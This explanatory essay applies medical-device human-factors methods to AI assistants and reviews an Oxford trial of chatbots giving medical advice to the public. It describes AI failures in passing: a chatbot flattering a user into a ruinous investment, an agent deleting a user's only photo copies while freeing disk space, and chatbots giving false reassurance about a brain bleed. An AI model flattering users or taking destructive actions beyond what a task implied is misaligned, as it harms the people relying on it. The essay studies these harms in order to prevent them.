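# Finding harms that ordinary well-meaning users trigger in AI assistants

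## What counts as harm from ordinary use

AI assistants are chatbots and agents that run on language models and take instructions in ordinary language. A chatbot replies in text, while an agent also acts on files, programs or websites. Both can harm well-meaning users. A user might act on a bad answer to an honest question, or lose data after giving an agent a routine job. Medical device makers have dealt with similar harms for decades, since an infusion pump or a glucose meter can also injure a well-meaning person. They have developed terms for these harms and methods for finding them before release.

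Suppose a person with a severe headache tells a chatbot where it hurts, how bad it is, and that light makes it worse. They do not mention that the pain went from nothing to unbearable in under a minute. A headache that starts like that can mean bleeding around the brain, which is an emergency. The chatbot replies that this looks like a migraine and suggests a painkiller and a dark room, and the person goes to lie down.

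It is hard to blame the bad outcome on either the person or the chatbot. The person left out how fast the pain began, which was the most important fact, but had no way of knowing that it mattered. Not knowing such things is much of the reason people ask. The chatbot never asked about it, but its reply was a fair guess from what the person had written.

### Use error, and why it is no longer "user error"

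The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives a partial answer in its guidance on human factors engineering, the practice of designing products around what people can and will do. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that meets four conditions: the maker expected the user to behave differently, the result differed from what the user expected, device failure was not the sole cause, and harm followed or could have.

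A user's omissions count as much as their actions. In the FDA's draft guidance for drug makers, *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), the simplest example of a use error is a user who skips a task. A user who doesn't tell a chatbot about the onset of a headache fits that example well enough. It is harder to say what the maker expected the user to do, because a chatbot rarely comes with a list of what to report, and its maker may never have thought about headaches.

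The definition deliberately leaves out carelessness and fault. The older term was "user error", which the FDA still used in 2000 in *Medical Device Use-Safety* (Kaye and Crowley, 2000) to describe the incidents that makers had to report. William Hyman had already argued against it in a 1995 trade editorial, "The Issue Is 'Use,' Not 'User,' Error". According to the trade magazine Today's Medical Developments, the new term, "use error", inverts the blame, so that even a lapse of attention becomes something the device should have allowed for.

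Kaye and Crowley illustrate the difference between "user error" and "use error" with blood glucose meters. Diabetes often damages eyesight, yet some meters had very small displays. If a misreading is user error, the patient should look harder next time. If it is use error, the maker sold a tiny display to people with failing eyes, and the remedy is a bigger display, which later models had. For the headache, the corresponding remedy is a chatbot that asks how quickly the pain came on before offering any reassurance.

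The psychologist James Reason made the same distinction for accidents in general, between blaming the person closest to the error and looking at everything that contributed to it. The second approach assumes that people are fallible even in the best organisations. *It is time to talk about people* applies his account to health care.

A new term does not guarantee a change in how people assign responsibility, though. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* argues that sorting incidents into technical failures and use errors can put responsibility back on individuals without anyone openly blaming them. The category records what the person did but omits how the screen, the workflow or the employer led them to do it. The same concern applies directly to AI. An incident log entry such as "User omitted key symptom" would be true, but it could easily end the inquiry before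 anyone asks why the user left the symptom out.

### Abnormal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse

The FDA does not require makers to design for abnormal use. In 2016 it defined this as an intentional act or omission that amounts to reckless use, violative use or sabotage, and that the maker could not reasonably prevent through interface design. It revised the wording in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, abnormal use is now a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that no further reasonable control in the interface could address.

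Under both versions, a deliberate act counts as abnormal use only if the maker could not reasonably have prevented it. Johner Institute, which advises device makers, finds the same condition in the international usability standard IEC 62366-1 and says the committees' reasons for including it remain a secret. The condition matters in a case described in a Medtec China article, where a relative changes the settings on a patient's ventilator, knowing that only a technologist should. She acts deliberately, but a login screen would have stopped her, so her act does not count as abnormal use and the maker still has a problem to fix.

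The new wording could matter for AI assistants. Many carry a notice that they make mistakes and that users should check important information. It would be hard to call someone reckless for not checking under the 2016 definition, but under the revised one a maker might argue that ignoring the notice is a deliberate omission that violates normal use. The maker would still have to show that no reasonable change to the design could have helped, which seems hard when it can change the software every week.

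ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for devices, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use the maker did not intend, "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour" (quoted by Johner Institute). The term does not imply bad intent. The FDA's 2016 guidance does not formally define it, but asks makers to evaluate such misuse as far as possible, including use by people for whom the product was not meant. Johner Institute gives the example of a patient who shares a single-use lancet with family members although the instructions forbid it. Its counterexample is a surgeon who uses a general-purpose disposable scalpel for experimental brain surgery, which no maker could reasonably have predicted. Its rule of thumb is that anything that has happened once is foreseeable.

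By that rule, a clause in the terms of service changes very little. Even if a company states that its general-purpose chatbot is not for medical advice, people will describe their headaches to it, and after the first such conversation the company can no longer call the next one unexpected.

### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

Three more terms keep the stages of an accident apart, and the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), a draft that the agency made final in May 2026, has a line for each:

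- A hazard is a potential source of harm.
- A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard.
- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

In the example, the false reassurance is the hazard, a person with a bleed reading it at home is the hazardous situation, and brain damage from the delay is the harm. If the headache was a migraine, the same reply does no damage, but it is still a hazard because the next reader may have a bleed. This is why the definition of use error includes results that *could* do harm.

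The mention of property is useful when assessing agents, which can damage a company's records without affecting anyone's health. Most people would say that a chatbot harms someone if it flatters them into a ruinous investment, but it damages neither their health nor, in any ordinary sense, their property. Applying the device makers' vocabulary to AI assistants therefore requires stretching "harm" to cover bad decisions about money, work and relationships.

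### Why a wrong answer that someone believes is both kinds of hazard

The FDA draws device-failure hazards and use-related hazards as two overlapping circles, with hazards that involve both in the overlap. Device-failure hazards, such as a part that overheats or leaks current, come from the product itself, however the user behaves. Use-related hazards come from the interaction between user and device. They occur when the user cannot read, understand or act on what the device presents, or when the device works contrary to the user's expectations.

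Assistants can produce device-failure hazards and use-related hazards separately. If a hospital connected a language model directly to a pump and the model sent a wrong dose that nobody read first, the hazard would come from device failure alone. If a chatbot correctly told someone to call an ambulance, but only at the end of eight paragraphs, and the reader stopped after three, the hazard would be use-related alone.

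The headache reply belongs in the overlap because the harm needed both a faulty output and a person who acted on it. Trusting a correct reply would have been harmless, and the wrong reply would have done nothing if the person had doubted it and phoned a doctor. The person's omission also helped produce the faulty output. Kaye and Crowley note that the way someone uses a device can itself cause the device to fail. Their example is a home test whose owner misunderstands the calibration, sets it wrongly, then uses the test with perfect technique and makes a health decision based on the false result. Likewise, the headache conversation went wrong at the input, but the output looked normal and a sensible person followed it.

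One can object that believing the reply is not an error at all. People consult a chatbot to use what it tells them, and its maker knows this. If the maker expected the user to trust the answer, then the trust was not "different from that expected", so the event does not meet the strict definition of use error and the problem is a defective product. This objection has some merit, but it oddly implies that a maker could turn the same event back into a use error by adding a line that tells users not to rely on the answers.

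The objection is right about the label, but the hazard still belongs in the overlap. The FDA's account of use-related hazards is wider than its definition of use error. It includes cases where the interface leads people to misinterpret information, where the product demands more knowledge or judgement than they have, and where the maker did not consider a way of using the product that it could have anticipated. A fluent, confident and wrong paragraph about migraine fits all three. The FDA defines the interface as every point of contact between user and device. One can separate a glucose meter's sensor from its screen, but a chatbot's reply is both the measurement and the display, so it is hard to tell an error in its content from an error in how it comes across.

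The FDA wrote its guidance for medical devices, so placing a general chatbot in its diagram is an analogy with no regulatory force. Still, testing only the model or studying only the users would miss part of the problem, which lies both in the model and in what people type and believe.

### Three routes to harm

Ordinary use of an AI assistant leads to harm by three main routes.

- **Unprompted harmful output** is a harmful reply to a request that neither asked for harm nor tried to provoke it: a user asks for help wording a note to a friend about stopping their medication, and the chatbot congratulates them on the decision.
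- **Overreliance** is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong: a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, gets a figure that is twice too high, and measures it out.
- **An underspecified instruction** leaves out a limit or detail that the user takes for granted: someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and it deletes the only copies of their photographs.

A single case can involve more than one route. The headache reply was harmful although nobody had asked for harm, and the person then trusted it too much. That person and the user in the laptop case also both left out something that a knowledgeable human helper would have asked about. The mistake is harder to catch in the laptop case. A person can still doubt a paragraph of advice after reading it, but an agent may finish the deletion before its user has anything to doubt. The decisive act of trust came earlier,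 when the user gave the agent access to the disk.

### Red teaming starts from a different person

AI developers also look for harm through red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system produce it. A red teamer might pose as a poisoner and keep rewording a request until the assistant provides a recipe. Usability methods, such as use-related risk analysis and formative testing with users during development, start with a user who wants help rather than harm.

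The split between ordinary and adversarial use of AI assistants roughly matches the one device makers draw between normal and abnormal use. The FDA regards abnormal use as generally beyond the reach of human factors methods, so device makers set aside the sabotage that red teamers start with. But Medtec China does not call it abnormal use when a diabetic hacks and reprograms an insulin pump, because better encryption would make the pump harder to hack. By the same reasoning, if a developer could reasonably block a trick for bypassing an assistant's safeguards, it cannot dismiss the trick as abnormal use.

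The headache conversation has few of the signs a red teamer looks for. It contains no attack and no dangerous request for a filter to stop, and the harmful message is a kind paragraph about migraine. A tester who knew that the speed of onset mattered could deliberately leave it out and see how the assistant responded, but they would first have to think of that omission.

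## How medical-device makers look for use errors

The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors gives medical-device makers a routine for finding use errors, so they don't have to rely on a tester happening to think of the right omission. The maker describes who will use the product and where, breaks its use into small tasks, lists what could go wrong in each, rates the harm, and marks a task as critical if an error in it could be serious. It then chooses controls, watches people use the product, and changes the design when they have trouble.

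The international usability standard IEC 62366-1 also covers this process. When the FDA revised its guidance in August 2026, it brought its definitions closer to the standard's. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL, reports that the agency's core expectations stayed the same, so the 2016 text is still a fair guide to the process.

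The main working document is the use-related risk analysis, a table with a row for each task. The FDA described it in July 2024 in a draft for makers of drugs that come with a delivery device, such as prefilled pens. As of May 2026, the FDA's website still marked that document as a draft, "not for implementation". Guidance for ordinary devices, however, became final that month. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a talk by two members of the FDA's human factors team, presented a very similar table from that guidance.

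### Users, settings and interface

The FDA's list of what to record about users includes strength, eyesight, memory, literacy, emotional state and willingness to learn a new device. Its list for settings includes rooms too dim for reading a display or too loud for hearing an alarm, places where several models of the same device stand side by side, and moving vehicles, which shake the device. The FDA also counts packaging and training as part of the interface.

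Many use errors come from a mismatch among these. The FDA gives the example of an electronic dial that turns the opposite way from earlier mechanical dials. The dial works, and a newcomer might use it correctly, but a nurse with twenty years on the old model will probably turn it the wrong way.

Makers also use the descriptions to decide who must take part in later tests. The FDA treats two groups of users as distinct if their characteristics would probably change how they interact with the device, or if they do different tasks with it. Nurses and patients who use the same device are distinct groups, and so are children and adults.

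### From tasks to a table of risks

The FDA lists seven tasks for a hand-held blood glucose meter: insert a test strip, lance a finger, put blood on the strip, wait, read the number, interpret it, and decide what to do next. An observer can't see someone misinterpret a number, so analysts consider what the user has to perceive and work out at each step, as well as what they do with their hands. Some tasks only require knowledge, such as knowing the danger of using a particular device in oxygen-rich air, and makers test these by asking questions.

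For each task, the analysts ask which errors users might make, what would lead to them and what harm could follow. They can learn about errors people have already made with similar products from complaint files, sales and training staff, and the FDA's public database of device incidents. Under the FDA's 2024 draft, they also consider repetition, since an error that does nothing once may do harm if the user makes it every time.

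The draft ends with two rows from the analysis of an imaginary autoinjector, a pen that injects a drug when the user presses it against the skin. Turned on its side, the table looks like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|
| User task | Pull off the pen cap | Press the green button to the injection site and hold for 10 seconds |
| Possible use error | User does not pull the cap off at first | User holds the button for less than 10 seconds |
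| Potential harm | Treatment starts late, with no significant effect because the drug is not urgent | User gets too small a dose, and even one such error may weaken control of symptoms |
| Critical task | No | Yes |
| Risk control | Ridged cap that comes off with a pull of 1–2 newtons, and a diagram in the instructions | Instruction to press and hold until a click sounds |
| How the maker tests the control | Validation study, plus a separate check of the pulling force | Validation study |

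The "No" for the cap assumes that the drug can wait and that the user eventually gets the cap off. The first assumption fails for the emergency autoinjector for lay users described in the same draft. A delay there could kill the patient, so a stuck cap would be among the most serious errors in the table. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on use of human factors studies* quotes the agency stating the second assumption for a similar hypothetical product, in which "the user ultimately removes the cap". Someone who gave up and went without the drug would suffer a different harm, which would need its own row.

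Pressing the button is a critical task because a single short press can leave a patient undertreated. Under the 2016 guidance for devices, a task is critical only if an error could do *serious* harm. For products that combine a drug and a device, the FDA drops the word "serious", so a task is also critical if an error could weaken control of symptoms.

The controls don't match these ratings well. The harmless task is made easier by the device's design, with a cap that takes about the weight of one or two small apples to pull off, while the critical task relies on a line in a leaflet. The click helps, but only users who have read the leaflet know to wait for it. A pen that emptied in one second would leave far less room for error, if the drug allowed it. The product is fictional, and the FDA may not have meant the row as a model of good design, but it shows that a table can look complete even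 when the control in its most important row is weak.

### Working up from tasks and down from harms

Someone has to fill in the column of possible errors, and the FDA describes two standard techniques for doing so.

Failure mode and effects analysis begins with the tasks. A team brainstorms how each one could fail and traces each failure to its effects. The FDA suggests that the team include a patient or clinician who knows the device, a design engineer, and a human factors specialist. For the glucose meter, someone might think of a user who lances a finger with jam on it. Sugar gets into the sample, the meter reads too high, and the user injects insulin they do not need.

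Fault tree analysis starts with a hazard, such as an unnecessary dose of insulin, and works backward. The team asks what could lead to the hazard, and then what could lead to each of those causes. The team could also find the jam this way, but they might also find that a user could read a relative's stored result on a shared meter, which is easy to miss when going through the tasks one at a time.

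The FDA recommends following either technique with observation of real users, because both rely on what the team can deduce by itself, and use errors are often "surprising" to analysts. The guidance illustrates this with hypothetical test results. One user tries to pause an alarm but confuses the pause control with the off control, despite the word "silence" beside the symbol, and switches the alarm off permanently. Others enter a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms. Another ignores an overheating warning after seeing too many false ones. None of these users is especially careless, and each error seems obvious in hindsight.

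Analysis does have one advantage over observation, which is that a team can think through situations too dangerous to stage.

### Choosing controls

Once it has a list of errors, the maker decides what to do about them. The FDA takes its order of preference from ISO 14971, the risk management standard:

1. Make the design itself safe, for example with connectors that do not fit the wrong part, or by removing a feature that people select by mistake.
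2. Add protective measures, such as a guard, an interlock that blocks a dangerous action, or a low-battery alert.
3. Give information, in the form of warnings, instructions or training.

Information comes last because it depends on the user. People forget their training and may not have the manual at hand when they need it. The FDA still wants makers to supply information wherever a design change cannot remove the error completely.

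In one hypothetical case from the FDA's guidance, a user setting up a dialysis machine swaps the fresh and used fluid because the two containers look alike and have identical connectors. The maker could redesign the labels or fit different connectors that make the wrong connection impossible. The FDA's sample table lists a follow-up test with users only for the labels, because users can't make the error with the new connectors.

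### Formative testing

Formative tests take place while the design is still easy to change. The simplest is a walk-through, where a tester guides participants through using the device and encourages them to think aloud. In simulated use, participants work more independently on a realistic task, perhaps with the power off or with a manikin in place of a patient. The testers look for hesitation and confusion as well as outright errors. Early rounds can use a crude mock-up. The maker revises and retests the design until it is ready for a final test.

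The 2026 revision makes it clearer than the old text did that formative evaluation is meant to discover use errors. According to Research Collective, the definition now refers to exploring *unanticipated* use errors, in line with IEC 62366-1.

Formative tests can give misleading results. The FDA allows company employees to take part, but warns that they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it. Other participants may be better trained or more careful than real users, which makes problems look rarer than they are. But skipping formative tests saves little, because if the final test reveals design flaws that nobody looked for earlier, the FDA treats it as a formative test, and the maker has to fix the design and test again.

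### Validation testing

In a validation test, representative users try the finished product with its final labels and training. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, who between them perform every critical task. The manufacturer's employees normally cannot take part. If the product is for sale in the United States, participants should live there, because units of measurement and clinical habits differ between countries.

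Most of the other rules keep the test close to ordinary use. Participants are not allowed to think aloud, because people do not normally narrate what they are doing. They can have the manual if real users would have it, but the tester must not tell them to read it. If real users would get training, participants get the same training and then a break of an hour or even several days, so they can forget some of it. Each person testing an over-the-counter defibrillator gets one attempt, because users cannot practice first in a real cardiac arrest.

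Observers record use errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but recovers before it causes harm. Interviews follow, with neutral questions such as "How did that happen?" The interviews are necessary because some users never notice their errors, while others make none but are confused throughout.

The FDA illustrates the value of the interviews with a hypothetical infusion set, the tubing that carries fluid into a vein. Three participants start to purge the line while it is still attached to the patient. The observers see the error but cannot tell why it happened. In the interviews, all three say that the purge options on the screen confused them. Two people who made no error mention the same problem, which a count of errors would have missed. The maker redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error or reports any confusion.

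In the guidance's other example, several people testing a blood glucose meter prick a finger without first using a disinfectant wipe. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but they explain that "that's just not how I do it". Although the omission is deliberate, the FDA treats it as a use error rather than abnormal use. It accepts the residual risk because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the chance of infection. The case also shows that people may skip a precaution even when they have read and understood the warning.

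Validation tests have no numerical pass mark, such as 90% of first-time users programming an infusion pump in under five minutes. Israelski, who directed human factors at the drug company AbbVie, says in *Lessons Learned from Medical Device User Interface Design* that manufacturers gamed such targets by reporting that they had beaten them without explaining the failures that remained. The FDA wants an explanation of each failure that could cause serious harm. It will not accept a promise to fix the flaw in the next version, and a maker that offers a better manual or more training has to show with new data that the change works.

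### How much 15 people can find

The figure of 15 comes largely from one experiment. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested a time-sheet program on 60 people and then drew random groups from the 60 to see how many of the known problems each group would have found. Practitioners widely assumed at the time that five people were enough. The FDA's guidance reproduces the results from 100 samples of each size:

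| People in group | Problems found by the worst group | Problems found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |

Groups of five do well on average, and some of Faulkner's found 99% of the problems, but a maker runs its test once and can't know whether it drew a good group. The main benefit of testing 15 people instead of 5 is protection against drawing a poor one. The habit of using five persists. Eidel (2020), in *What's the Minimum Number of Users for a Usability Test?*, calls it a somewhat unwritten rule for tests under IEC 62366 and advises readers not to expect an explicit minimum in a standard.

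The FDA doubts that anyone can calculate the right number of test participants. Published estimates rest on three assumptions that do not hold in practice: that each problem has a fixed and known chance of affecting a user, that this chance is the same for everyone, and that finding one problem does not change the odds of finding another. The agency calls 15 participants a "practical minimum" and says that some devices need more.

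The arithmetic behind such estimates is still worth knowing. Suppose that a problem affects each user with probability *p*. One user misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent users all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of showing a problem that affects one user in 10, but a 0.15% chance for one that affects one in 10,000.

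If each participant independently has a probability *p* of running into a problem, the chance that none of *n* participants does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching the problem, this must equal 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small. A one-in-10,000 problem therefore needs about 30,000 participants. Having one nurse repeat a task 30,000 times is not equivalent, because those trials are not independent.

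The same equation helps to interpret a test in which nothing went wrong. Solving it for *p* shows that if none of *n* people had an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, used the rule in its planning. If none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the rule to samples larger than 30, so a test with 15 people needs the exact calculation, which gives 18%. A validation test of that size could therefore miss a use error that affects nearly one user in five, though the chance of that is only about one in twenty.

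Using an average probability can make the formula overestimate how many problems a test will find. Imagine a device in which half of the problems each affect one user in two and the other half each affect one in a hundred. The average probability is about 26%, so the formula predicts that 15 people will find 99% of the problems. They would actually find practically all of the common ones but only 14% of the rare ones, or 57% altogether. Faulkner's percentages have a related weakness, because they are shares of the problems that 60 people found and so leave out any problem that none of the 60 met.

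A test with 15 people can still catch a rare error if its designers know which situation to stage. Suppose an alarm sounds in one use out of 1,000, and one person in 10 then presses the wrong button. The error happens once in 10,000 uses, so 15 people using the device normally would almost certainly not make it. If the tester sets off the alarm for every participant, the chance of seeing the error at least once rises to 79%. The FDA wants makers to include rare but dangerous scenarios for roughly this reason, though it concedes that they can be hard to identify. Testers rely on the earlier analysis to decide which ones to stage.

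Some makers might want larger tests for commercial reasons alone. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* weighed the cost of extra participants against the losses from errors that a test misses. For a real test of a needle-free adrenaline injector, the initial estimate of the best sample size, based on the first 20 participants, was 100.

### Severity rather than probability

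ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. But the FDA goes mainly by severity when it decides which use errors need attention, because the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine and many errors are unknown until somebody watches people use the device. Given the arithmetic above, a maker could not justify calling an error a one-in-10,000 event based on a 15-person test.

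Ranking errors by severity is useful for a product with millions of users. If ten million people each perform a task once, a one-in-10,000 error happens about 1,000 times. If that error could kill someone, the maker cannot drop it from the list for being unlikely and has to look for a design that prevents it.

The approach also ignores how often an error happens. A fatal error that happens once in ten million uses gets the same rating as one that happens once in 10,000, although the second would threaten a thousand times as many people. Mild harms get little weight even when they are common. An error that gives one user in ten a bad night's sleep would affect a million people out of ten million, but for a device, the task behind it would not count as critical, and the maker would not have to test it in the validation study.

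The FDA's reason for setting probability aside is also weaker after release. Before launch, nobody can estimate how often people will make an error, but once a product has millions of users, its maker can measure this within weeks if it records both the errors and the number of uses. It would then make sense to choose what to look for by severity and what to fix first by measured frequency.

### Does the process reduce harm?

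The evidence that this elaborate process works is weaker than one would hope. The FDA says in its guidance that many makers have needed fewer design changes and costly updates after launch, and that safer products lower the chance of recalls and liability, but it gives no figures. The purge example, in which a redesign removes an error completely, is invented.

Incident reports cannot easily show how common a use error is, since they rarely come with a count of how many people used the product without trouble. Drug regulators face the same difficulty. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. A fall in reports after a redesign could mean fewer injuries, fewer users or less interest in reporting.

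Still, the process very likely prevents some injuries. Simulated use can expose errors that a team did not foresee in discussion, and a connector that fits only the correct port cannot be plugged into the wrong one. It is much harder to say how many injuries the process prevents, or whether the benefit comes from the tables, the tests or the preference for design changes over warnings.

The drawbacks are easier to see. Eglovitch (2024), in *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance on use-related risk analyses*, reports complaints that the FDA's 2024 draft guidance did not make clear which drugs it covers and used terms such as "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, although ISO 14971 keeps them apart. A trade group for makers of biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs, added that the FDA had missed its own deadlines for reviewing test plans, so companies had to either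 wait or run the study and risk a later objection.

Partly to limit this burden, the FDA lets makers of modified devices submit a written rationale instead of a new validation test if they have objective evidence that the existing controls still work (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). It requires the least when a change doesn't affect the interface, users, setting, labels or training. For example, Fiala and Maiorana describe software that detects lesions in the gut. If the maker improves the detection algorithm but the screen stays the same, a conclusion and a short summary are enough. That is reasonable when the algorithm and the display are separate parts, but in a chatbot they aren't, so updating the model also changes what users read.

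## The Oxford trial of chatbots giving medical advice to the public

ChatGPT handles more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. A medical device maker would watch representative people try a device on realistic tasks before releasing it to that many users. In 2024, a team led from the University of Oxford ran roughly this kind of test on three large language models (LLMs) already available to the public.

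Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two medical cases to act out. Three doctors had drafted ten cases about people who fall ill in everyday life. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each case until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case. The cases included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

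The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Those with a chatbot could talk to it for as long as they liked. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or the website of the National Health Service (NHS). The researchers then asked everyone which healthcare service they needed and which conditions they had in mind. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

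### How participants did

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the cases, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, their odds were one to two, or 0.5. The control group's odds were then 0.88, which is a probability of about 47%. The control group was therefore about 40% more likely to name a relevant condition, not 76% more likely, as the odds ratio is easily misread to mean.

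The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose a course of action, so the chatbots had no measurable effect on the decision that mattered most. Overall, about 43% of responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

A developer could almost certainly have exposed the problem by testing the chatbots with five users. If 57% of users choose the wrong action, the chance that all five choose correctly is about 1.5%. The researchers needed a much larger sample, 1,298 people, because comparing the chatbots with search engines is harder.

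### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues also checked how often each chatbot mentioned a relevant condition at any point in its conversations with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
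| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Success fell by about 26 percentage points between the first row and the second, and by at least 34 more between the second and the third, so the larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a right answer. Command R+ did worst of the three when given the whole case. In conversation it mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Chance could explain some of these small differences between models, but they suggest that a developer could not safely choose the best chatbot for patients from the first row alone.

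To find out why the first loss happened, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant given a gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that would have pointed to gallstones.

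The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the case. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended that a participant in the UK call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

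Two participants acting out the cinema case told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had started suddenly. According to Science News, that participant described having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. That advice could have been fatal, because the case was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain.

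Bean and colleagues present the two replies as an extreme example of inconsistency, and Adam Mahdi, whose lab ran the study, told Science News that nobody knows why such subtle changes mattered so much. But only one participant mentioned that the pain came on suddenly, which is an important difference. Migraine was still a poor guess from the other participant's message, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, which is also an emergency.

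The second loss, between the chatbot's suggestions and the participant's answer, was less dramatic but affected more people. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants would have done almost as well if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. In Gavi's commentary on the trial, *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers writes that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when summing up.

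The replies often mixed good advice with bad, and a lay person has little basis for telling them apart, so it would be unfair to blame the participants' inattention. Some relied on the chatbot's tone, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But one participant noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it back to the right answer. Another deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions, though a designer cannot expect that from someone in pain.

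### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often measure a model's medical ability with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions from MedQA, a widely used set, choosing ones about the conditions in their cases. They compared the models' scores on these questions with the scores of people who used the models to work through the cases. The exam scores were higher than people's scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and case, and higher than their scores for choosing an action in 26. In several combinations, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the case. The two sets of scores were largely unrelated.

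This is not very surprising, since someone else has already chosen the relevant facts to include in an exam question, and only the conclusion is left to work out.

Simulated patients did much better than the real participants, even though they also had to hold a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a case and let it consult each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time.

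The simulated patients also varied much less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one, so ten runs are more like one person repeating a task ten times than like ten different people.

The simulations did not reliably show which cases would give people trouble either. If they had predicted people's results perfectly, people would have scored 10 points higher on any case where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, giving a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. With only ten cases per model, the margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest relationship, but not a close one.

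I would not write simulated patients off entirely, some might say, since they did pick up part of the problem.

That view has some merit. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the models when given the whole case, and that drop would have given a developer good reason to look further. But the simulated patients were no worse than the models at choosing what to do, so a developer relying on them would have been falsely reassured about the decision that matters most.

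Other researchers have found specific differences between simulated and real users. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark for user simulators, found that language models told to act as users write noticeably longer and more polite messages than people do. Simulators given a detailed profile, with background information and a writing style, wrote more like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that when GPT-4o played a customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of real people's messages. Another simulator included nearly twice as many specifics, such as ID numbers, in each message as people did. The paper says simulated users like these create an "easy mode" for the systems under test.

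In tests of medical chatbots, the extra detail is probably the most serious of these flaws. A simulated patient that volunteers everything in its case cannot show what happens when a person leaves something out. Telling the model that it has no medical knowledge may not help much, because the instruction doesn't remove the knowledge that leads it to mention a sudden headache. Direct comparisons of simulators with people are also rare, as *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) points out, so developers often have to take a simulator's realism on trust.

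### Objections to the trial

An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* calls the comparison with the models' high scores on their own somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. The objection is fair. The models received a complete case written by doctors, and patients don't write like that, so 94.9% is better read as an upper limit than as what a good conversation would achieve. The researchers also added the tests of models alone after they had registered their plan for the trial. Neither point affects the comparison between chatbot users and the control group.

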